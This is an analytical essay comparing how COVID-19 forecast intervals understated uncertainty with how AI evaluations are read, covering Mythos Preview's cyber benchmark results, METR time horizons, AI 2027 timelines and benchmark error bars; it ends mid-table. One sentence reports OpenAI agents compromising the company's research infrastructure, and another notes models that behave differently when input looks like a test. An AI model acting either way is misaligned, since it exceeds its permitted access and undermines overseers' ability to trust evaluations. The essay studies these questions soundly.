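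*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, urged policymakers to treat Mythos and the wider trend as a national security risk requiring urgent action. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) relayed an economic interpretation of the token results, that if spending more always finds more flaws, defenders will have to outspend attackers. That argument was still stated as a conditional, though AISI had tested budgets only up to 100 million tokens.

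Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who suspected hype and complained that the test conditions and the role of humans were unclear. Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, responded to criticism that his explainer video was too alarmist, and said he was "50/50" on the question in his title.

Epoch AI made the question easier to answer by separating two abilities that much of the coverage had treated as one. An attacker must first find a flaw and then develop an exploit, a way of using the flaw to do something unauthorised. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about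 three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Some commentators had said that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI found that these commentators had often relied on tests of the weaker early version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks too easy to show a difference between the models. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a large gap.

Evidence on finding flaws was much weaker, because no suitable benchmark existed. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of credits for using the model, and an older model might also have found many more flaws with the same funding. Epidemiologists had the same problem interpreting rising case counts when countries expanded testing.

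Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage probably lay in judging their severity and raising fewer false alarms overall. Epoch AI still thought wide access to the model would force everyone to fix software much faster. On this evidence, Anthropic's claim of a leap holds for exploiting flaws but remains unproven for finding them.

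### Extending a trend

Predicting what models will do next year requires extending a trend. AISI tracks how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and revised it to 4.7 months by February 2026. Over two years, that revision raises the projected increase from eightfold to 34-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster rate, and it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

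The best-known trend of this kind is METR's time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) put the 50% horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes and its doubling time at about seven months. A working month is 167 hours, or 200 times as long, so the horizon would have to double between seven and eight times to reach it. If each doubling took seven months, that would happen in the second half of 2029, a little before METR's own date of 2030. If each took four months, it would happen in the second half of 2027.

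Both dates are scenario projections because they assume that a particular rate will continue. Journalists can confuse one rate with another. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original paper reported about seven months.

Extrapolations can also be too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The following month METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. At least some of the time, the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take humans longer than eight hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her guess to more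 than 100 hours. She also wondered whether the measure would still mean much at that length, because people usually split a project of several months into shorter pieces.

Task length may be an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, each doubling of task length adds roughly the same difficulty, so the unevenness is a reason to distrust the older part of the trend more than the recent part.

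The bigger uncertainty is whether doublings will get faster. Suppose models need ten more doublings to reach some milestone, and the next doubling takes six months. If they all take six months, the milestone is 60 months away. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it is 39 months away, and if each takes 20% less, it is 27 months away. If each takes 10% more time, it is 96 months away. The early data points would look much alike in all four cases.

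In the 20% case, the doublings come so quickly that the horizon becomes infinite after 30 months. This may describe something real. A main author on the time-horizon paper wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that an AI as generally capable as a person arguably would have no limit on task length, so growth should speed up eventually, but he warned that there is little data on how fast it will do so. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing this one parameter can move the forecast arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

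### AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed

The AI Futures Project is a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people within a few years. The story relied partly on METR's trend and assumed the trend would speed up. AI 2027 is a scenario because it follows one possible course of events in far more detail than anyone could predict.

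The AI Futures Project's later timelines updates are forecasts, since they give the authors' actual expectations. At first, the group's forecasting model used METR's time horizon to estimate how much computing power and algorithmic progress an "Automated Coder" would need. The group defines this as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Between the model's publication and the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

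By August the group was looking for better evidence. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how much horizon growth would accelerate. They added methods based on company revenue and on AI's effect on software engineers' speed, and preferred these new methods.

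The November update moved the dates much further. Earlier that month, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks, and guessed that AI assistance caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) noted that even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance.

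They now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", though their methods give somewhat different dates. Extending engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, while one version of the full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. The METR report was the biggest influence on the new dates. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the report was not a controlled experiment, and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative.

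Many readers took the 2025 scenario for a forecast from the beginning. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises a January 2026 post in which the group behind the scenario corrected media reports about their changing dates and explained that they were never confident that human-level AI would arrive in 2027. But they had put the year in the title, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write the scenario, recommended it partly because of Kokotajlo's record of accurate predictions. The title and the recommendation encouraged readers to treat the scenario as a forecast, which the group later had to correct, much as Imperial's use of "would predict" encouraged the same reading of Report 9.

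METR's graph, a set of measurements with a trend line, had a similar reception. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share it often imply or say that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* said the latest results turned the dial "from feverish to panicked".

It is now harder to defend the group by distinguishing between a scenario and a forecast. In a November headline, the group announced that the intelligence explosion looked set to happen in 2027 "after all", and Kokotajlo had testified to a US Senate subcommittee on disaster management in September. Readers who treat 2027 as the group's prediction are now right, provided they remember the condition about a slowdown.

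### Do the benchmarks describe real work?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that data from inside AI companies contradicts both METR's chart and the AI 2027 scenario. He compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. For the best models on 1 September 2026, he estimates that METR's method would give 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares each company's data with the benchmark estimate for the same model.

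Naam calculated the 26.7 hours by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into time horizons; METR did not measure it. His Google data comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, and his OpenAI data comes from the company's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). *Research acceleration* estimates how often AI agents completed, without human help, the tasks that researchers gave them. The first two rows below are OpenAI's estimates. The other two come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses, in which success falls smoothly as tasks get longer.

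| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

This is a rough calculation from two groups of tasks, and the 80% horizon lies well outside both. Still, the result is close to Naam's 12 minutes and supports his claim that the 80% horizon has grown slowly. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, faster than METR's original trend. Over these seven months, agents at OpenAI got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

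An 80% horizon is also a fragile measure of real work, because some requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If a quarter of the tasks were like that, even a perfect model would fall short of 80% at every length, and its 80% horizon would be zero. METR's January note makes the same point about measuring 99% reliability with a benchmark that contains faulty tasks. A single horizon for "research work" averages over very different jobs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 79% for checking training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

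METR and OpenAI may also mean different things by an hour of human work. METR timed skilled professionals on tasks that required no knowledge of a particular project, and according to the January note, AI companies' own engineers would be faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for someone who already knows its code, a task it puts at two hours could take METR's testers considerably longer. That would narrow the gap, though probably not by a factor of 33.

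OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned which tasks agents handle well, part of the improvement is due to the researchers. If they became more ambitious, the agents improved more than the figures show. An AI classifier also judges whether each task succeeded. An earlier report, published in September and also called *Research acceleration* (2026), left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report had needed at least one human intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" able to do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim was also conditional, since the intern worked under human direction.

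Another reply to Naam is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has not published comparable data, and Naam criticises it for the redactions in METR's report. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of its research in August, up from under 1% in February. But "led" means completing most of a task under human supervision, which is an easier standard than OpenAI's.

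METR accepts part of Naam's argument. In July, it wrote that benchmark problems often do not reflect research at the leading companies (METR, 2026). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that progress remained exponential on some tasks, but that models were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

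Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an AI can handle unsupervised in an office. METR had already said so in its January note. His title also claims that the charts are wrong, but OpenAI's figures do not support that for the growth of the 50% horizon. His objection also has less force against the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, which relies mainly on METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. AI could be doing so even if agents fail at many of their tasks, provided that the failures are easy to spot and the successes save enough time.

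### When a warning changes what happens

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its test results, and the Glasswing companies used the model to fix their software. If few serious attacks follow, critics can call the warning a false alarm, and Anthropic can say the warning worked. Britain had the same argument over the projected 50,000 COVID cases a day that did not occur in October 2020.

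Epoch AI reports that sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and that its launch did not cause a catastrophe. The comparison was sensible to try, but the Mythos Preview scores often came from the weaker early version, so GPT-5.5's uneventful launch is weak evidence of what the stronger version would have done.

Epidemiologists could not replay March 2020 without a lockdown, but AI evaluators can run part of their counterfactual, because a company can keep a copy of a model and of the software as it was before the repairs. Testers could have the model attack the old software, with ordinary defences switched on, and then the repaired version. If it broke into only the old version, the danger was real and the repairs helped. If it broke into neither, the warning was probably exaggerated. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and incident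 response, which would supply the missing defenders. Giving an older model the same budget on the same software would also show how many of the Glasswing discoveries had required Mythos Preview.

These tests would show what the model could have done, but not whether anyone would have used it for an attack. To find that out, investigators would have to check whether attackers used the same flaws against organisations that were slow to install the repairs. The arrival of an equally capable model with fewer restrictions would also provide evidence, although many of the flaws Mythos Preview found might no longer exist by then.

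The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that frontier AI development will not slow down, but its forecasters are calling for a pause because they want it to slow down. If governments impose a long pause, the forecast will no longer apply, but that would not make it wrong. If development continues at full speed and AI still cannot replace the best researchers at the end of 2027, the forecast will have been wrong.

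A partial slowdown would be harder to judge, and OpenAI has already had one. In the summer of 2026 it paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 7 August it imposed further restrictions because of early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of what this freed, so the total hardly changed. The forecasters would need to say in advance whether an episode like that counts as a substantial slowdown, because afterwards each side will have a reason to prefer a different answer.

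## What pandemic forecast intervals left out

A reader can remember every condition attached to a forecast and still misread its range. On 31 March 2020, about half of American states reported more deaths than the upper limit of the 95% interval a leading model had forecast the day before. If the intervals had been right, this would have happened in one or two states. The intervals accounted for only some kinds of uncertainty.

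### Where the uncertainty comes from

An epidemic forecast can go wrong for several reasons, and published intervals usually covered only some of them:

| Source of uncertainty | Example | Usually in the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy data and chance | A state reports the weekend's deaths on Tuesday | Yes, at least partly |
| Unknown parameters | Nobody knows exactly how soon an infected person becomes infectious | Often, for the parameters the modeller varied |
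| Form of the model | The model has no care homes | No |
| Future policy and behaviour | People stay at home before the government tells them to | Rarely |
| New variants | A more transmissible virus arrives next month | Rarely |

A common way to produce a forecast interval is to run the model many times, drawing the unknown parameters from a plausible range each time, and then discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results. Every run uses the same equations, so if those equations leave out care homes or hold behaviour constant, the interval cannot reflect outbreaks in care homes or changes in behaviour.

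Even the parameters are harder to estimate than a good fit to past data suggests. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, found that several sets of assumptions gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive care admissions but very different numbers of people infected and immune. For example, 1,000 deaths could mean 100,000 infections with a fatality rate of 1%, or 200,000 with a rate of 0.5%. Both fit the deaths so far, but they leave different numbers of people who can still be infected, so the forecasts eventually diverge.

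*Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2021) uses a compartment model in which people's behaviour alters the transmission rate. In this model, a relatively small change in behaviour delayed the epidemic's peak by up to 50%.

### Scoring an interval

The simplest check on a set of intervals is coverage, the share that contained the outcome. But a forecaster who knows nothing can reach 95% coverage by giving an extremely wide range 19 times out of 20 and an extremely narrow one the other time.

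The interval score also takes width into account. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out for epidemic forecasts. If the interval runs from *l* to *u* and is meant to miss the outcome a share α of the time, then:

score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, if it missed)

Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval α is 0.05, so each unit of miss costs 40 points. Suppose one forecaster expects between 90 and 110 deaths next week, and another expects between 50 and 170:

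| Actual deaths | Score for 90 to 110 | Score for 50 to 170 |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 20 | 120 |
| 112 | 20 + 40 × 2 = 100 | 120 |
| 120 | 20 + 40 × 10 = 420 | 120 |

The narrow interval scores better if it contains the outcome or misses it by only two deaths, but a miss of ten deaths incurs a large penalty.

The multiplier of 2/α gives forecasters a reason to report their uncertainty honestly. Raising the top of a 95% interval by one death always adds one point to the penalty, but removes 40 points if the outcome is higher still. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of a higher outcome is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so the forecaster expects the best score by leaving a 2.5% chance on each side, which is what a central 95% interval is supposed to mean.

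The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub used the weighted interval score, which combines the scores of 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%, with the error of the median prediction. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, a study of American flu forecasts up to 2025, still uses this score alongside coverage.

### The IHME forecasts

The model that missed so often in March 2020 came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. IHME released it on 26 March to estimate deaths and shortages of hospital beds and ventilators, and it came up at White House press conferences within days. According to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, IHME objected that compartment models assumed random mixing and so ignored changes in behaviour. IHME instead fitted a statistical curve to recorded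 deaths.

Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, compared IHME's forecasts of deaths in each state with the numbers that Johns Hopkins University recorded. They began with the easiest task, predicting the next day. Over the first four days they checked, recorded deaths fell outside the 95% interval in 51% to 76% of states. More recent data did not help. For 1 April, the intervals forecast three days ahead contained the outcome in 43% of states, but those forecast the day before contained it in only 24%.

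IHME updated the model in April, and coverage of next-day deaths rose to between 74% and 100%. But the intervals were much wider, and the central predictions were no more accurate. A major revision in early May narrowed the intervals again, and next-day coverage fell to 45%.

Some of these misses probably reflect reporting delays. On Monday 30 March, reported deaths were below the interval in 47% of states and above it in 26%. The next day, they were below it in 16% and above it in 51%. States often report few deaths at weekends and catch up afterwards, which would produce this pattern. Marchant and colleagues concluded that the May version systematically predicted too many deaths, but three of the four days they checked were a Saturday, Sunday and Monday. On the fourth, a Tuesday, the misses were split fairly evenly, with 25% of states below their intervals and 20% above. Reporting delays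 may explain much of the direction of the errors, but an official checking the forecast against the next day's figures still needed an interval that allowed for those delays.

The form of the model may also have made the intervals too narrow. Thorén and Gerlee (2024), in *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface*, explain that a model with few parameters usually gives narrower intervals than a flexible one that fits the same data equally well, because a few parameters can be estimated more precisely than many. They say this is typically true of models such as IHME's. An interval can therefore be narrow just because the modeller chose a simple curve.

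### Twenty-eight models over 79 weeks

The Forecast Hub provides a much larger test. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored forecasts of weekly deaths from late April 2020 to October 2021. They compared 28 models, including the hub's ensemble and a baseline that took last week's deaths as its central prediction and based its range on past weekly changes. These are some of the results for the 50 states, one to four weeks ahead:

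| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Error relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 90% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes (best single model) | 93% | 0.63 |
| IHME's later model | 59% | 0.79 |
| Baseline | 88% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR (lowest coverage) | 31% | 1.37 |

The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline, but the best single model was nearly as good. The ensemble's advantage was consistency. It ranked in the top half of models for more than three quarters of its forecasts, although it ranked first less often than any other model. Officials could not have known in April 2020 which single models would do well, so the ensemble was the safer choice. Sherratt (2024) reports in *Collaborative outbreak modelling for decision support* that a European ensemble was also more accurate than the set of models it combined.

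The baseline contained no epidemiology, yet its coverage was higher than that of 24 of the other 27 models. A likely reason is that its range came from past changes in deaths, which already reflected new policies, public fear and reporting delays, whether or not anyone had modelled them. IHME's later model had lower overall error than the baseline, but its intervals missed the outcome about four times in ten.

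The hub had asked teams to allow for all possible changes in policy, behaviour and the virus. But most forecasts depended on assumptions about them, and only seven of the 28 models explicitly assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period.

Combining the models dealt with only part of this problem. From late July 2020, the ensemble took the median of the teams' values at each probability level. Suppose three models give intervals of 100 to 200, 300 to 400, and 500 to 600 deaths. The median of the lower ends is 300 and the median of the upper ends is 400, so the ensemble's interval is 300 to 400. The first and third models put almost all their probability outside that range, but their disagreement does not widen it. The ensemble's good coverage probably came from placing the range better and limiting the influence of overconfident models.

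Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead, but average coverage hardly changed for most models. That average includes periods of rapid change in deaths, when models generally predicted too few deaths as a wave rose and too many as it fell. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell within the ensemble's 95% intervals. This shortfall was generally larger at four weeks than at one. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained at least 95% of outcomes, but they were very wide.

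Forecast intervals can have good average coverage and still perform poorly at turning points. For example, if coverage is 95% in the four fifths of weeks when little changes and 70% in the rest, the average is 90%. However, Cramer and colleagues warn against scoring models only at turning points, because that would reward a model that predicted a dramatic change every week.

Case forecasts did worse than death forecasts. Recent cases help predict deaths, but cases respond sooner to a change in transmission. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the reported case counts as cases grew in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead intervals did this badly. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last published set, most states' reported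 cases fell outside the intervals at every horizon.

### Varying the inputs of CovidSim

To learn how much of an error came from the parameters, researchers have to change the parameters and run the model again, because forecast records don't contain that information. Edeling and Crommelin of CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, did this with British and Polish colleagues for CovidSim, the Imperial College model behind Report 9.

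CovidSim has 940 inputs, many of them irrelevant to COVID-19. With advice from Imperial, the team chose 60 to explore and reduced these to the 19 that mattered most. It then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, in which the government closed schools and imposed social distancing whenever intensive care admissions passed a threshold.

The team measured uncertainty by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It averaged about 0.2 across the 19 inputs. For predicted deaths, it was 0.61 in the scenario with stricter control and 0.39 in the other. CovidSim therefore amplified the relative uncertainty in its inputs about threefold in the stricter scenario, which is the 300% figure in the team's summary, and about twofold in the other.

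Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in predicted deaths in the stricter scenario and about two thirds in the other. They were the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before people with symptoms isolated, and the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The first two depend on how people and governments respond to the epidemic, so better laboratory research on the virus could not have determined them.

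In the stricter scenario, Report 9 had given a single figure of 8,700 deaths. The average across the new runs was almost twice that, and the highest plausible results were five or six times as high. The UK's actual deaths were still well above the range for most of the period with data. The comparison is an imperfect test of the model, because neither scenario exactly matched what the UK did and the simulated epidemic began too slowly. But it shows that adding parameter uncertainty to a model does not guarantee a range that contains the outcome.

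Edeling and Crommelin argue that a single figure is especially misleading when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a model predicts a peak of 3,000 intensive care patients and the country has 4,000 beds. If the standard deviation is 40% of the prediction and the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a one in five chance of running out of beds, even though the plan looks safe from the single figure.

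They add that "none of this is an argument against modelling". Peter Coveney of University College London, who worked on the study, makes a similar point in CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions* and credits Imperial with publishing the code that made the test possible.

### How models "domesticate" uncertainty

No model can include everything that might happen. Thorén and Gerlee say that modellers "domesticate" uncertainty by turning some open questions into parameters with tidy ranges and leaving others out. The resulting interval describes the uncertainty that remains after those choices.

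Modellers may leave out a source of uncertainty because it lies outside their field, because their software cannot represent it, or because it is so large that including it would make the results useless. In the last case, the interval is narrow because the uncertainty was too large to include.

New variants are an example. A modeller could in principle include every way the virus might evolve, but the forecast would then cover almost any outcome. Most short-term models assumed that the current variants would continue to dominate. This was usually harmless in a forecast of next week's hospital admissions, but it was a much larger omission in a projection for the following winter, as the failures of long-range scenarios later showed. Omicron was established in most countries only about six weeks after it was detected in South Africa.

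Including more in a model doesn't always improve its forecasts. In early April 2020, a detailed simulation of Sweden projected 90,000 deaths by 1 June if existing measures continued. About 6,000 people had died by the end of May, without any major change in restrictions. The simulation included households, workplaces, travel, schools, hospital admissions and people's reactions to reported deaths. Thorén and Gerlee suggest that the researchers had brought in uncertain assumptions from too many fields for any one team to judge. This is plausible, but they acknowledge other possible explanations and did not test theirs by removing parts of the model.

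They also accept that modelling usually requires domestication, so an omission is a problem only if it matters for the decision. Future variants, for example, matter to a minister setting a timetable for the next six months, but not to a hospital manager ordering oxygen for next week.

### Nguyen's case against raw model output

*Confidence in Covid-19 models* (Nguyen, 2024) argues that a model's output is a fact about the model, and becomes a claim about Britain only when somebody explains how closely the model corresponds to Britain. The philosopher James Nguyen thinks modellers should have given ministers that explanation.

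Report 9 gave separate death tolls for different values of R and different policies, but no range around each figure. If the government did nothing, deaths ran from 410,000 with R at 2.0 to 550,000 with R at 2.6. This range shows only the effect of changing R, though a reader could easily take it for the range of possible outcomes. The model had no care homes and no essential workers who had to keep travelling. Nguyen argues that people could already have suspected in March 2020 that such gaps mattered.

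The government's website warned that the results were not a forecast and were subject to uncertainty. Nguyen considers this warning inadequate because it didn't separate uncertain parameters from flaws in the model, or say how much either might change the results. He wants modellers to report what they themselves believe will happen, why, and how confident they are, as climate scientists do.

One objection is that this replaces a reproducible calculation with personal judgement. Nguyen replies that "mechanical inaccuracy is still inaccuracy", and that methods for correcting a model automatically need data that did not exist in mid-March. He is right that a reproducible calculation can be wrong, but he offers no evidence that the experts' own ranges would have been better. Neil Ferguson's statement that UK deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000 was a judgement about the real world, much like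 those Nguyen recommends, and the figure was far too low.

### Decisions that could not wait

The modellers' best reply is that governments had to decide within days, even without a complete account of the uncertainty. Sherratt, who worked on the British response, notes that modelling may be the only tool of its kind available during an outbreak. *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling* describes such a case in Hawaii, where officials had to decide whether to convert hotel rooms or a convention centre into extra hospital space. They had few or no epidemiologists to advise them, so they used the IHME forecasts on the web. Hawaii had had fewer than five deaths, so IHME estimated its hospital demand using a ratio of hospital admissions to deaths taken from seven harder-hit places.

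A rough range can still rule out an option if the option fails across the whole range. Suppose a model predicts that under some policy, patients will need six times as many beds as hospitals have. Even if that prediction is three times the true figure, they will need twice as many beds as there are.

Report 9 found that the relative effectiveness of different policies did not depend on whether R was 2.0 or 2.6, or whether the virus killed 0.25% or 1% of those infected. On 16 March, SPI-M-O judged it "very unlikely" that isolating cases and their households and shielding vulnerable people would keep critical care from being overwhelmed. It drew on four papers, one from Imperial and three that used models with quite different structures. Their agreement made it less likely that the conclusion depended on a peculiarity of Imperial's model, CovidSim, though all four could still have shared a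 mistaken assumption.

Nguyen answers that a short, frank account of a model's weaknesses needs no new data or computing time. Imperial had used an earlier version of CovidSim to study influenza, so its team presumably already knew many of the weaknesses. Both sides have a point. Waiting to describe the omitted uncertainty fully would have been a mistake, because it was unlikely to make the milder policy acceptable. But the same models also supplied figures for bed numbers and expected deaths, and an error of a factor of two or three in those figures could change the decision.

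### Reading the interval as the whole uncertainty

An official who prepared for the top of a 95% interval would have expected to fall short about one time in 40. Deaths exceeded the top of the next-day forecast interval in about a quarter of states on 30 March 2020 and in about half on 31 March. The risk of falling short was also greatest as a wave was rising, when it mattered most, because models tended to predict too little then.

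When IHME's intervals narrowed in May, they contained the outcome much less often than the earlier ones had. The same official could easily have concluded from the narrowing that the forecasters had learned more and that a smaller reserve of beds and staff would be enough. Someone choosing between two models could have made a similar mistake by trusting the one with the narrower range.

Officials could also easily have overestimated the value of waiting. Another week of data can reduce the uncertainty about how fast a virus is spreading now, but it helps much less in predicting whether people will stay at home next month or whether the government will tell them to. An official who waited for the interval to narrow before deciding might have gained little, while an epidemic that doubled every four days would have more than tripled in a week.

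## What the error bars on AI evaluations leave out

An AI model that solves 30 of the 50 tasks in a benchmark scores 60%. If the tasks are independent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points on each side, so the model's success rate on a much larger pool of similar tasks could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. Halving the interval's width would take 200 tasks.

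This range accounts for chance in which tasks the benchmark contains, but not for faulty tasks, weak prompts or a model that behaves differently when its input looks like a test. An official who treats the range as all the uncertainty makes the same mistake as one who relied on the upper end of an IHME forecast interval in March 2020.

### Related tasks and repeated attempts

The formula assumes that success on one task has no bearing on success on the next, but benchmarks often contain several tasks of the same kind. METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of up to 20 similar tasks each.

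Suppose the 50 tasks form ten groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the score is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large. The standard error grows by a factor of √3, from 7 points to 12, and the interval widens to 24 points on each side. If the model always solves or fails all five tasks in a group together, the 50 tasks provide only as much information as ten, and the interval is 30 points on each side.

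Repeated attempts at one task have a similar problem. METR usually has a model try each task six to eight times. Fithian calculated that if those attempts were independent, they would all have the same outcome for about 60% of model-task pairs. In METR's data, the figure was 83%. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore mostly reflects a mixture of tasks the model can and cannot do.

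The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this problem in a February 2026 report, NIST AI 800-3. According to Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, the report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's score on the benchmark's own questions, from generalised accuracy, how well it would do on similar questions. Suppose a model always solves the same 30 of a benchmark's 50 tasks and always fails the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is 60%, and running the test again would not change that. The estimate of its generalised accuracy still has an interval of 14 points on each side, because the model might have scored higher or lower on another 50 tasks.

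NIST's researchers found that evaluators confuse the two, and often calculate an interval by a method that does not match the accuracy they are reporting. The researchers analysed 22 AI models on three benchmarks using a statistical method common in biology and educational testing, which separates the variation between questions from an AI model's inconsistency on the same question. This method relies on its own assumptions, which the researchers want evaluators to state.

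In the AI Security Institute's test, Mythos Preview took over one simulated network in three of ten attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 65% for its success rate on that network. Most readers wanted to know about other networks, but the ten attempts can't provide an interval for those because they contain no information about how much networks differ.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

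A time horizon is a point on a fitted curve, so its interval takes more work to calculate. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the steps. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It tries out tools and settings on a small practice set, then runs the AI model on the main tasks. Finally, it fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length.

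A March 2026 research note by METR sets out the curve, which is equivalent to:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

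Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour, which is close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6. Then (1/4)^(1/β) is 1/12, so β is ln 4 ÷ ln 12, or about 0.56. The whole curve follows from those two numbers:

| Time a human would need | Predicted success |
|---|---|
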